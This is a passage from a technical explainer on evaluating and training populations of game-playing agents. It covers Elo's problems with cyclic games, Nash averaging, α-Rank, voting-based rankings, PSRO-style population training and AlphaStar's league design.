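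Relying on order alone makes the ratings very sensitive to noisy results. Suppose 20 agents have a perfect ranking, except that the bottom agent happens to win 51% of its recorded games against the top one. That single result closes a cycle through all 20, and the rule then requires them all to have the same rating. In Vadori and Savani's experiments, a cycle ran through every agent in 67 of the 81 sampled populations, so the potential could not separate any of the agents in those populations.

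### Better predictions without a ranking

Given enough data, several numbers per agent predict matches better than one, but in a cyclic game they do not identify the best agent. On a disc that represents rock-paper-scissors, some values of v are negative or zero for any choice of axes, so strength is no longer meaningful. Sorting the three moves by u/v anyway could put any of them first, because rotating the disc can change the order without changing any prediction.

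The separate rating in mElo still ranks the agents, but it is an average over the population, so extra copies of one agent can change it, as they can an Elo rating. Potential-based ratings avoid a false order by giving agents equal ratings.

A training system could use the better predictions from these ratings to choose opponents. But it needs a ranking to decide which agents to copy, and in a cyclic population the ranking depends on how much weight each opponent receives.

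## Rankings based on equilibria, evolution and voting

An evaluator can derive opponents' weights from the payoff matrix instead of weighting all opponents equally. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) do this with Nash averaging, which measures every agent against an equilibrium mixture of the population.

### Nash averaging

The method turns the log-odds matrix L into a game between two evaluators. Each evaluator chooses a mixture of agents, and the payoff is the average log-odds of one side's agents beating the other's. If the first evaluator uses weights p and the second uses weights q, the first receives

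sum over i and j of p(i) · L(i, j) · q(j),

and the second loses the same amount. Let p* be the equilibrium mixture of this game. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mixture:

score(i) = sum over j of L(i, j) · p*(j).

No agent beats an equilibrium mixture, so no score can be above zero. Agents with a positive weight all score zero, because the mixture ties with itself and its result against itself is the weighted average of its members' scores. If none of those scores is positive and their average is zero, each must be zero.

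In an additive population, Nash averaging gives all the weight to the highest-rated agent and scores every other agent as its rating minus the top rating, so the order is the same as Elo's. If every agent's average log-odds are zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, all agents get equal weights and tie.

Most populations lie between these extremes. Take the three agents from the earlier decomposition, where agent 1 beats agent 2 with log-odds of 1.25, agent 2 beats agent 3 by the same margin, and agent 3 beats agent 1 with log-odds of 0.5. In a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the log-odds of the match between the other two. The weights are therefore 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12, and all three scores are zero:

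| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.25 · 2/12 − 0.5 · 5/12 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | −1.25 · 5/12 + 1.25 · 5/12 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0.5 · 5/12 − 1.25 · 2/12 | 0 |

Agent 3 has the lowest average rating but has as much weight as agent 1, because it is the only agent that beats agent 1. Agent 2's weight has to be small, since agent 1 would beat any mixture that contained much more of agent 2. Agent 2 has the smallest weight but the same score as the others, so the weights don't measure skill.

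Some games have several equilibria, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weights as evenly as possible, and prove that it is unique. Voting theorists had found the same idea decades earlier and called it the maximal lottery, as Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*.

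### Copies of agents and tasks

Nash averaging avoids Elo's problem with copied agents. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, and adding a copy of C makes Elo rank B first. Before the copy is added, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3. Afterward, A and B keep their weights, each C gets 1/6, and all the scores remain zero. Because the two Cs have identical results, any split of C's third between them gives the same scores, and the entropy rule selects the even split.

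This argument requires the original equilibrium to be unique, but Balduzzi and colleagues do not include that condition in their theorem. Suppose A and B tie with each other, A beats C with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 2. Any mixture of A and B is then an equilibrium, and the entropy rule gives each a weight of one half. If a second copy of B is added, the rule gives one third to A and to each copy of B, so A's weight falls and C's score drops from −1.5 to −1.67. Exact ties are rare in measured results, so this exception seldom matters.

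Test suites have the same problem with copied tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. They address this with a game in which one side chooses agents to achieve high scores and the other chooses tasks to keep the scores low. An agent's skill is then its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

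In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to between 0 and 1. The agents included a human baseline and a program that pressed buttons at random. The human baseline tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the better-than-human results reported at the time came from a suite with too many games that suited the programs.

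The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. All agents with a positive weight automatically tie for first, so humans only needed to be hard to replace on some of the heavily weighted games. The analysis also used whichever equilibrium the solver returned instead of the one with the highest entropy. If there were several equilibria, a different one could have given different scores.

### Ties, jumps and hostile opponents

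Nash averaging can also hide differences between agents. In the three-player example where Elo reverses the order, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Nash averaging puts all the weight on player 1, which corrects the top of the ranking. But players 2 and 3 tie, with scores of −0.20, because only their results against player 1 count. If player 3 did slightly better against player 1, it would rank above player 2 despite losing to it 95% of the time.

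A small change in the data can also change the weights abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by gradually adding an additive game to a three-agent cycle. Just before the cycle disappears, agent 3 barely beats agent 1, and the weights are close to 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Once agent 1 barely beats agent 3, agent 1 has all the weight. Agent 2's score then drops from 0 to −1.5, equivalent to about 260 Elo points, although its own results have barely changed.

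They do prove a form of stability that they call "quite weak". If every measured log-odds entry is within some distance of its true value, no agent can beat the calculated mixture by more than that distance, even if the mixture's weights are far from the true ones.

They concede three further limits. The results are only as good as the set of agents and tasks supplied, and the method ignores differences between tasks that don't affect how those agents perform. Users can't set the weights themselves, even when they have good reasons to prefer different ones. Finally, using the equilibrium means assuming an opponent that looks for weaknesses, which may be wrong for designing a training curriculum.

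### Ranking by simulated evolution

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank agents by how long each would dominate a population that evolves by mutation and imitation. For a symmetric two-player game, the model works as follows:

1. All m members of a population use the same agent, σ.
2. One member switches to another agent, τ, chosen at random. This is a mutation.
3. Two random members are compared repeatedly, and the first may copy the second. The probability of copying is a logistic function of α times the difference in their payoffs, so a larger α means stronger selection.
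4. Mutations are so rare that τ either takes over the population or dies out before the next one.

If d is τ's payoff against σ minus σ's payoff against τ, the probability that τ takes over, called the fixation probability, is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if d = 0. With 50 members, α = 0.1, and payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a mutant that always beats the current agent takes over 18% of the time. An equally good mutant takes over 2% of the time, and one that always loses takes over about once in 100,000 attempts.

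The formula gives the probability of each takeover directly, so there is no need to simulate the individual members. The population's history then reduces to a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is an agent that the whole population uses. With n agents, the probability of moving from σ to τ is ρ/(n − 1). Every move is possible, so the chain has exactly one stationary distribution. This distribution gives the long-run share of time that the population spends on each agent, which determines the ranking.

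In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each move for any value of α, but α matters when the margins differ. Omidshafiei and colleagues give a biased version of the game whose equilibrium weights are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. When α is very small, payoffs hardly matter, so the shares are nearly equal. At intermediate values, the population plays paper most often. At large values, the shares return to a third each, because a mutant almost always takes over if it wins and almost never does if it loses, however large the margin.

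Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing. The final ranking therefore depends on which agents beat which, not by how much. The three agents with weights of 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12 under Nash averaging each get a third under α-Rank. An agent that beats all the others gets all the weight, as did the most complete of seven AlphaGo versions.

α-Rank gave more varied results for 56 saved versions of the chess program AlphaZero. The final version came first with a share of 0.39, followed by one from 94% of the way through training with 0.22. A version from 86% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several later ones. When Omidshafiei and colleagues repeated the analysis at successive stages of training, both α-Rank and Nash averaging sometimes gave weight back to an older version that had lost it, and a training system that had deleted that version could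 not have tested against it.

For the ten soccer teams from the study by Liu and colleagues, α-Rank's top three were C, A and B. Nash averaging gave all its weight to these three teams, while α-Rank also gave a share to three others. α-Rank includes more agents because it keeps any agent that the population can keep returning to through a series of takeovers, whereas an equilibrium may give that agent no weight.

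Copies of an agent affect the ranking, although Omidshafiei and colleagues do not discuss them. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and there are two copies of C, the shares at large α are 1/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/5 for each C. Two of the three possible mutants now beat A, while only one of three beats B or either C, so the population leaves A sooner and A's share falls. With ten copies of C, A's share falls to 1/21 and B's rises to 10/21. Adding copies of C thus moves B from a tie to first place, as it does under Elo. Copies do not affect which of the other agents keep a share at large α.

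### Noise and computing costs

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studied how many games α-Rank needs when results are noisy. With a fixed α, reasonably accurate rankings of the soccer teams took on the order of 1,000 games per pairing. A larger α required more games because stronger selection magnifies small errors in the payoffs.

In the limit of infinite α, the ranking depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, but many games are needed to tell close payoffs apart. The number needed to rank the agents correctly with a given confidence grows with the inverse square of the smallest payoff gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. For ten agents, payoffs between −1 and 1, a smallest gap of 0.1 and 90% confidence, their formula gives about 6,600 games per pairing.

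Rowland and colleagues therefore propose playing more games only where a comparison is still uncertain. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops testing a comparison when the intervals for its two payoffs no longer overlap. With ten soccer teams there are 900 such comparisons, and the strict versions of the algorithm used up their budget of 100,000 games. No procedure can be certain to settle an exact tie in a finite number of games, so near-identical saved versions of an agent are a difficult case. Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate the range of shares each agent could have given the remaining uncertainty.

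Omidshafiei and colleagues present α-Rank as practical for games with many players, in which equilibria are hard to compute. The calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. In a game with several distinct player roles, each state specifies one agent per role. Six roles with four agents each give 4⁶ = 4,096 states, and 25 roles with two agents each give about 33.6 million.

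Yang, Tutunov and colleagues argue in *α^α-Rank* (2020) that this growth makes the method impractical beyond a small number of players. They developed an approximation that samples the chain instead of storing it, and ran it on up to 33 million states. Its theoretical worst-case complexity is similar to that of the original. α-Rank has no computational advantage over equilibrium methods in two-player zero-sum games, because a standard linear program finds an equilibrium efficiently. Researchers still use α-Rank for cooperative problems, such as the graph-colouring task in Koliou and Vouros (2025), *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*.

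### Equilibrium ratings for many players

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In other games, players can have shared interests, and choosing strategies independently makes it hard for them to coordinate. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together. The first gets a payoff of 3 if both choose Bach, 2 if both choose Stravinsky and 0 if they choose differently, and the second has the opposite preference. If they randomize independently, as in the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, they often end up at different concerts, and the first person averages only 1.2 from either choice.

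Marris and colleagues instead recommend a coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows players to coordinate. A mediator draws a choice for every player from a known joint distribution, and each player must decide before the draw whether to follow it. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain by refusing and always making one fixed choice. If the mediator picks Bach for both players half the time and Stravinsky for both otherwise, the first player receives 3 when Bach is picked and 2 when Stravinsky is picked.

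An agent's payoff rating is its average payoff in the draws that select it. In two-player zero-sum games, these ratings equal the Nash averaging scores when the joint distribution is the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute with many players because its conditions are linear, but the number of joint choices still grows exponentially with the number of players.

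An agent that the mediator never selects has no payoff rating. To avoid this, Marris and colleagues use approximate equilibria that give every joint choice at least a small probability. This can require very precise calculations when some agents are much weaker than others. A looser approximation is easier to calculate but moves the ratings towards plain averages.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to the 2018/19 season of English Premier League football. Liverpool had the better head-to-head record against every club except Manchester City. City only broke even against Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle, and Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, who beat Leicester, who beat Chelsea. The equilibrium put most of its weight on this group, so it rated Leicester and Crystal Palace, both mid-table clubs, level with City. Each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so the cycle could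 easily be noise. An equilibrium rating treats the payoff matrix as exact, so one lucky result can bring a mediocre agent into the top group.

They also suggest using these ratings as the fitness score in population-based training. In the earlier simulation of rock, paper and scissors agents, selection by average score kept shifting the population toward the latest winner. With equilibrium ratings, all three moves would have equal fitness as long as each was present, so selection would not favor any of them. Any improvement would have to come from each agent's own learning.

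### Agents as candidates in an election

Voting theory offers another way to combine conflicting comparisons. In Voting-as-Evaluation, agents are the candidates, and each task provides a ballot that ranks them by score. In a game, each match is a ballot that ranks the players who took part. Ballots record only the order, so scores from different tasks don't have to be rescaled, as they were when Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated agents on Atari. But a win by one point then counts as much as a win by a thousand.

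A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats every other agent in a majority of direct comparisons. Many voting rules always rank such an agent first if one exists. The Kemeny-Young rule also produces a full ranking, choosing the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. In the worked example, that order is 1, 2, 3. It contradicts agent 3's 62% win rate against agent 1, while any other order contradicts at least one of the 78% win rates.

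Copying a candidate can change a Kemeny-Young ranking, although some other voting rules are unaffected by copies. With two extra copies of agent 3, the order 1, 2, 3 would contradict three pairings, because all three copies of agent 3 beat agent 1. Placing agent 1 last contradicts only its win over agent 2, so Kemeny-Young now ranks it last instead of first, even though its results have not changed.

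Copied tasks are a problem for voting too, because each copy adds a ballot. In the earlier example with three tasks, the first two rank the agents A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, B, A. Agent A wins both of its comparisons by two ballots to one. Adding the variant of the third task makes every comparison a tie, at two ballots to two.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, note two practical obstacles. Kemeny-Young becomes too expensive with many agents, since even ten agents have 3.6 million possible orders. It is also unclear how well voting methods work when many comparisons are missing. Their own method gives each agent a numerical rating θ. Whenever a ballot places a above b, it adds a loss of

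1 / (1 + e^((θ(a) − θ(b)) / τ)),

where τ controls the smoothness. The loss is near 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the ballot and near 1 if they clearly disagree. The total is therefore a smooth approximation to the number of mistakes, and gradient descent can reduce it. Elo's log loss, by contrast, has no upper limit, so a few very surprising results can have a large effect on its ratings.

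Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating when the loss is minimised. In the example where Elo misranks the players, the method would put player 1 first. On 865 sets of ballots from a public archive, its rankings disagreed with the best possible order on between 0 and 4.3% of pairs on average. In simulated tournaments, it was the most accurate of the methods they compared when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also came closest to the best ranking on held-out results from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people.

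These results support the method for producing a single order from sparse data, but the order within a cycle is still not meaningful. In rock-paper-scissors, three different orders each contradict only one result, so choosing one of them as the full ranking is arbitrary.

### Returning a set of top agents

Some methods avoid this choice by returning a group of agents instead of a ranking. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) uses two kinds of group from voting theory. The top cycle contains every agent that can reach all the others through a chain of wins. If there are no ties, these are also the agents that keep a share under α-Rank at large α. The uncovered set is stricter and excludes an agent if some other agent beats both it and everyone it beats. If there is a Condorcet winner, each group contains only that agent.

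Membership can change suddenly when a win rate crosses 50%, so Alqithami replaces the yes-or-no tests with smooth scores, which a neural network can learn from. With the smoothing temperature set to 0.035, changing every win rate by up to one percentage point moves a top-cycle score by at most 0.07 and an uncovered-set score by at most 0.21.

The smoothing can also rank the wrong agent higher. In one example, A beats B and C 50.1% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the only true member of both groups, but B gets the higher uncovered-set score. Elo reverses rankings in the same way.

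The measured gains are small. In a synthetic test with 24 alternatives, training with the uncovered set raised the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct group, from about 0.63 to 0.67, but the model found the exact group only 1.2% of the time. On 36 sets of human rankings, a simple statistical method based on counts scored 0.874, slightly above the best learned model's 0.870.

The best agent can also depend on the context, such as the prompt or the group of users. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate payoff matrix for each context and train a model to predict its equilibrium. The agents with positive weight in the equilibrium are the winners for that context. Human preference data usually compare only a few agents on any one prompt, so the method also models which comparisons were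 collected and corrects its estimates accordingly.

To avoid sudden jumps, Ma and colleagues add a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how far it can move when the payoffs change. One version penalises uneven weights and can also take into account the resources needed to run each agent. A strong penalty pushes the weights towards an equal share for every agent on the list, so copies of an agent affect the result again. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted the same trade-off when they considered a more stable approximation to the Nash equilibrium that was not invariant to copies.

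### Copies, stability, cost and order

The table compares the methods for a population with cycles. "Small changes" means changes in the measured win rates.

| Method | Effect of copies | Effect of small changes | Cost | Full order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | can change the order | gradual | very low | yes |
| Nash averaging | none if the equilibrium is unique | weights and scores can jump | low for two players | no, top agents tie |
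| α-Rank, large α | can change the order within a cycle | shares can jump when a favourite changes | grows exponentially with the number of players | no, agents without a share tie |
| Payoff ratings | copies get equal ratings | more gradual with looser approximations | grows exponentially with the number of players | partly, agents in a cycle tend to tie |
| Kemeny-Young | can change the order | order can flip | too high for many agents | yes |
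| Soft Condorcet Optimization | can change the order | order can flip | moderate | yes |
| Top cycle and uncovered set | none on other agents | membership can jump, smooth scores change gradually | low | no, a set |
| Context-dependent equilibrium | can change the weights | limited by the penalty | requires training a model | no, a set for each context |

Which weakness matters most depends on the ranking's purpose. A public ranking has to put agents in order, and a voting method can do this from incomplete results. Nash averaging or a set of top agents is better suited to a population of saved networks, which contains many near-copies, provided there are enough matches to identify the favourites. Ties at the top are not a problem when choosing training opponents, because the equilibrium weights also specify how often to play each one.

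## Training against a population instead of a single opponent

Equilibrium weights can set how often each existing agent serves as a training opponent. But training also has to produce new agents, and in a game with cycles a new agent can beat its predecessor without being an improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) therefore measure the progress of the whole population.

### The gamescape

Each row of a payoff matrix lists one agent's results against every opponent. A mixture that picks one of its agents at random before each match has results equal to a weighted average of those agents' rows. The gamescape is the set of all such averages:

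gamescape = { sum over i of w(i) · A(i, ·) }, for all weights w(i) ≥ 0 that add up to 1,

where A(i, ·) is row i of the antisymmetric payoff matrix. In rock-paper-scissors the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). These three points are the corners of a triangle, and the gamescape is the whole triangle. The even mixture is the point in the middle, (0, 0, 0). Against the same three opponents, a population with only rock and paper covers just one edge of the triangle.

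Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the gamescape. A second scissors agent has the same results as the first, so the triangle stays the same. In an additive population, any two rows differ only by a constant, so the gamescape is a line segment.

To compare two populations P and Q, Balduzzi and colleagues let each side choose a mixture of its own agents. If p and q are the equilibrium mixtures of this game, the relative population performance is

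v(P, Q) = sum over i in P and j in Q of p(i) · φ(i, j) · q(j),

where φ(i, j) is the payoff of agent i against agent j. In an additive game, v is the rating of P's best agent minus the rating of Q's best agent. The table shows how three populations perform against a full set of rock, paper and scissors.

| Population | Best mixture | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | all rock | −1 |
| Rock and paper | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | −1/3 |
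| Rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 each | 0 |

In any game, adding an agent to a population while keeping all the old ones never lowers the population's performance. If population Q's gamescape contains population P's, then Q has a mixture that reproduces the results of any mixture of P's agents, so Q can do at least as well as P against every other population. Self-play has no such guarantee because it discards the old version each time.

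Performance can also stay the same when the gamescape grows. Suppose three agents form a cycle in which each win is worth only 0.1, and three others form the same cycle with wins worth 1. Each population can mix its agents so that it never loses on average, so their relative performance is zero. But the second population's paper agent would earn ten times as much against an opponent that always plays its own population's rock. Effective diversity measures this difference:

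d(P) = sum over i and j in P of max(φ(i, j), 0) · p(i) · p(j),

where p is now the equilibrium mixture of P against itself. Rock-paper-scissors has three winning pairs, each with a weight of 1/3 · 1/3, so its diversity is 1/3. With wins worth 0.1, it is 1/30. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the equilibrium weight and the diversity is zero. A population can therefore improve and lose diversity at the same time, for example when someone adds an agent that beats rock, paper and scissors.

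### Four choices of opponent

Most methods for growing a population repeat the same loop:

1. Play the agents against each other to fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Choose a mixture of agents as the training opponent.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add it to the population.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced this loop in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The "oracle" is the training procedure in step 3. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains that an exact best response is rarely practical to compute, so the oracle only has to find a good one. PSRO keeps every agent in its population, whereas population-based training overwrites weak agents with copies of strong ones.

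The main difference between methods is the opponent they choose in step 2.

| Method | Training opponent | Rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | the latest agent | adds paper, scissors, rock and so on forever |
| Fictitious play | an even mixture of all earlier agents | keeps rotating, but the shares approach 1/3 each |
| PSRO with Nash | the equilibrium mixture | adds paper and scissors, then stops |
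| PSRO with rectified Nash | for each agent in the equilibrium, only the opponents it beats or ties | adds paper and scissors, then stops |

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, repeatedly adds a best response to the mixture of all past agents. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock and breaks ties by switching moves, it adds paper twice, then scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. The new agents keep rotating, but the numbers of rock, paper and scissors agents never differ by more than two. In any two-player zero-sum game, if the best responses are exact, the mixture converges to an equilibrium. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *A-PSRO* that convergence can be very slow when there are many strategies.

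The Nash version usually needs fewer agents because it gives no weight to opponents that have become irrelevant. If one agent beats all the others, the method becomes a form of self-play. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any new agent that beats the equilibrium mixture enlarges the gamescape. No mixture of existing agents beats the equilibrium, so none can have the same results as the new agent.

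The method fails when no agent can beat the equilibrium. In the disc game, where agents are points in a disc, any three agents that surround the centre have a mixture that ties with everyone. Training then stops, even if all three are close to the centre and win only narrowly. A more extreme case is a game with a move that always forces a tie. An agent that uses this move is an equilibrium by itself, so training can stop before any agent has learned the rest of the game. Such a population never loses on average, but it wins little against weak opponents.

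### Training on strengths or on weaknesses

Rectified Nash is meant to keep the population growing after it finds an equilibrium. Each agent with a positive equilibrium weight trains separately, and only against opponents it already beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues summarise the idea as amplifying strengths and ignoring weaknesses.

The disc game shows the reasoning behind this, which can seem backwards. In this example, rock is at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, measured anticlockwise, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. An agent's payoff against an opponent rises fastest when it moves in the direction 90 degrees clockwise from that opponent's angle. Rock trained against scissors moves in the 30-degree direction, which is mostly outwards. If it trains against paper instead, it moves in the 150-degree direction, inwards and straight towards scissors. The next table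 shows what happens if all three agents take a step of length 0.5.

| | Distance from centre | Size of each win, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 |
| Trained against the agent it beats | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| Trained against the agent it loses to | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Training agents on their strengths enlarges the triangle, but training them on their weaknesses shrinks it only if the new agents replace the old ones. After training against paper, the new rock lies exactly on the line between the old rock and the old scissors, so it is equivalent to a mixture of them and is redundant if they remain in the population.

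The argument also depends on each training step being small. A full best response lies on the rim of the disc whichever opponent the agent trains against, so with a perfect oracle, training against either a single opponent or a population could enlarge the gamescape.

Moving inwards also has an advantage, because the closer an agent is to the centre, the less it can lose to any opponent. Training on weaknesses is therefore reasonable if the goal is a single agent that is hard to beat, while training on strengths suits the goal of Balduzzi and colleagues, a population that covers as many strategies as possible.

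They also identify a way rectified Nash can fail. If every agent has a peculiar flaw that only a specialised opponent can exploit, the method will keep finding these exploits. The gamescape grows each time, but the result is a large population of specialists whose exploits don't work against other opponents.

### Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the four methods on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. In one cycle, the division (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0).

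Differentiable Lotto replaces Blotto's areas with 9 customers at random points in a square. Each player divides one unit of mass among several servers and chooses where to place the servers, and customers mostly go to the nearest ones. The score changes smoothly as a server moves, so gradient ascent can act as the oracle. In Blotto, where scores change in jumps, the oracle was a reinforcement learning algorithm.

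All methods had the same number of calls to the oracle. Balduzzi and colleagues then compared the resulting populations by relative population performance:

- Rectified Nash did best in both games over a wide range of training budgets.
- Fictitious play and the ordinary Nash version performed about equally well.
- Self-play came last in both games.

In Lotto, rectified Nash was also the only method that increased the area of the gamescape at every iteration.

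Self-play came last partly because of how the methods were scored. It produces a single agent, so the comparison matched its final version against whole populations. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every version from the self-play run and scored them together, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by less. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both fictitious play and the ordinary Nash version, so in that game saving old agents and mixing them well helped at least as much as choosing training opponents more cleverly.

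The budget did not include the matches needed to fill in the payoff matrix, and the number of these matches grows with the square of the population. Self-play doesn't need that matrix during training, so the comparison would be less favourable to the Nash methods in a game with slow matches.

### Criticism of rectified Nash

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* that rectified Nash trains only the current winners, even though a weak agent can have a useful specialty or lead to a stronger agent later. They also cite earlier work in which the method performed poorly on several tasks.

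Their counterexample adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others but earns only 0.4 for a win instead of 1. It is the best move. Ordinary PSRO finds it because it scores 0.4 against an even mixture of the other three, while each of them scores zero. Rectified Nash can miss it. Rock trains against an even mixture of rock, which it ties, and scissors, which it beats. Rock scores 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth move only 0.4, so the oracle returns rock. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the algorithm stops without finding the fourth move.

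This failure follows from the verbal description of rectified Nash but not from the published formula, which adds up the new agent's wins against every member of the equilibrium and ignores its losses. Under that formula, the fourth move scores 0.4 and the other three score 1/3 each, so a perfect oracle would find the fourth move.

Perez Nieves and colleagues replace effective diversity with a measure based on a determinantal point process, a probability model that draws random subsets of the population and rarely puts two similar agents in the same subset. The measure is the expected size of the subset, so near-copies add little to it. Unlike effective diversity, it doesn't drop to zero just because one agent dominates. Training rewards a new agent both for its payoff and for increasing this diversity.

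"Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games" proves that maximising its diversity measure enlarges the gamescape, the space spanned by mixtures of the agents' strategies. The paper also measures exploitability, the total amount that players could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero at an equilibrium. Across tens of games, its methods were at least as hard to exploit as other versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), and harder in most.

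Hu and colleagues point out that more diversity doesn't guarantee less exploitability. A new agent can be different from the rest without bringing the population closer to an equilibrium. Their own method uses a strategy's worst-case score,

V(π) = payoff of π against its best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, V is −1 for always playing rock, −0.5 for an even mixture of rock and paper, and 0 for the equilibrium. In any symmetric zero-sum game, V is zero at an equilibrium and negative everywhere else, and it has no local peaks where a search could get stuck. The method starts from the population's equilibrium mixture and shifts it slightly towards whichever pure strategy raises V most. Some small enough shift always raises V until the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. But the method has to search through all pure strategies, which is feasible for a payoff table and much harder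 when each strategy is a neural network.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of training against a population is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Two players build bases and armies in real time, and neither can see everything the other is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained 12 agents at once for 44 days (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). At intervals, they added a frozen copy of each agent to a "league", which eventually held almost 900 players.

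All the agents began by imitating human games, and a penalty kept them from straying too far from human play. They belonged to three groups with different opponents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, had to become good against everyone. They played 35% of their games by self-play and 50% against all past players in the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
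- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it added a copy to the league and restarted from the imitation network.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could handle. After adding a copy, each had a 25% chance of restarting.

An exploiter only has to find a flaw in the main agents, not play well in general. A frozen copy of it then stays in the league as an opponent until the main agents have fixed the flaw. Restarting the exploiters makes them look for different flaws.

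Ordinary fictitious play would choose past players with equal probability and waste many games on opponents that an agent always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead weighted each opponent according to x, the agent's win rate against it. Their default weight was (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. They used a second weight, x(1 − x), which favours even matches, for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because these learn little from losing every game. The table shows how often an agent would meet three past opponents under each rule.

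| Win rate against the opponent | 90% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hardest first, with p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| Even matches first | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The Capture the Flag system also favoured even matches, but it predicted them from Elo ratings. AlphaStar's league instead kept a running estimate of the win rate for every pair of players, so its matchmaker could pick out the opponents an agent was losing to, even within a cycle of players with equal ratings.

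AlphaStar's main agents concentrated on their weaknesses, the opposite of what rectified Nash does, and Perez Nieves and colleagues cite this as evidence against rectified Nash. But the two methods had different goals. AlphaStar needed one strong agent per race to play against strangers, and it got its variety from the exploiters, the restarts and the human data.

To see which parts of the design mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one race on one map. The first set left out exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, so a low number means the agent had forgotten how to beat an old strategy.

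| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random past players | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest first | 1273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, but agents trained this way forgot far more. This forgetting barely affected their Elo ratings. Training only against past opponents prevented forgetting but slowed learning, so the final system used both self-play and past opponents.

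The second set added exploiters. Relative population performance is given here as a win rate.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole much harder to exploit. But human data mattered even more. Without it, the main agents' Elo fell from 1540 to 149, well below the 936 of a network that only imitated people. In a game this complicated, a league can't supply good opponents if none of its members ever discovers a sensible strategy.

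AlphaStar's final main agents played 90 games on the official online ladder and won 61. Their ratings placed them above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for the network trained by imitation alone. The opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so the games did not test whether someone could learn to beat it with practice, as testers eventually did with the Capture the Flag agents on a fixed map.

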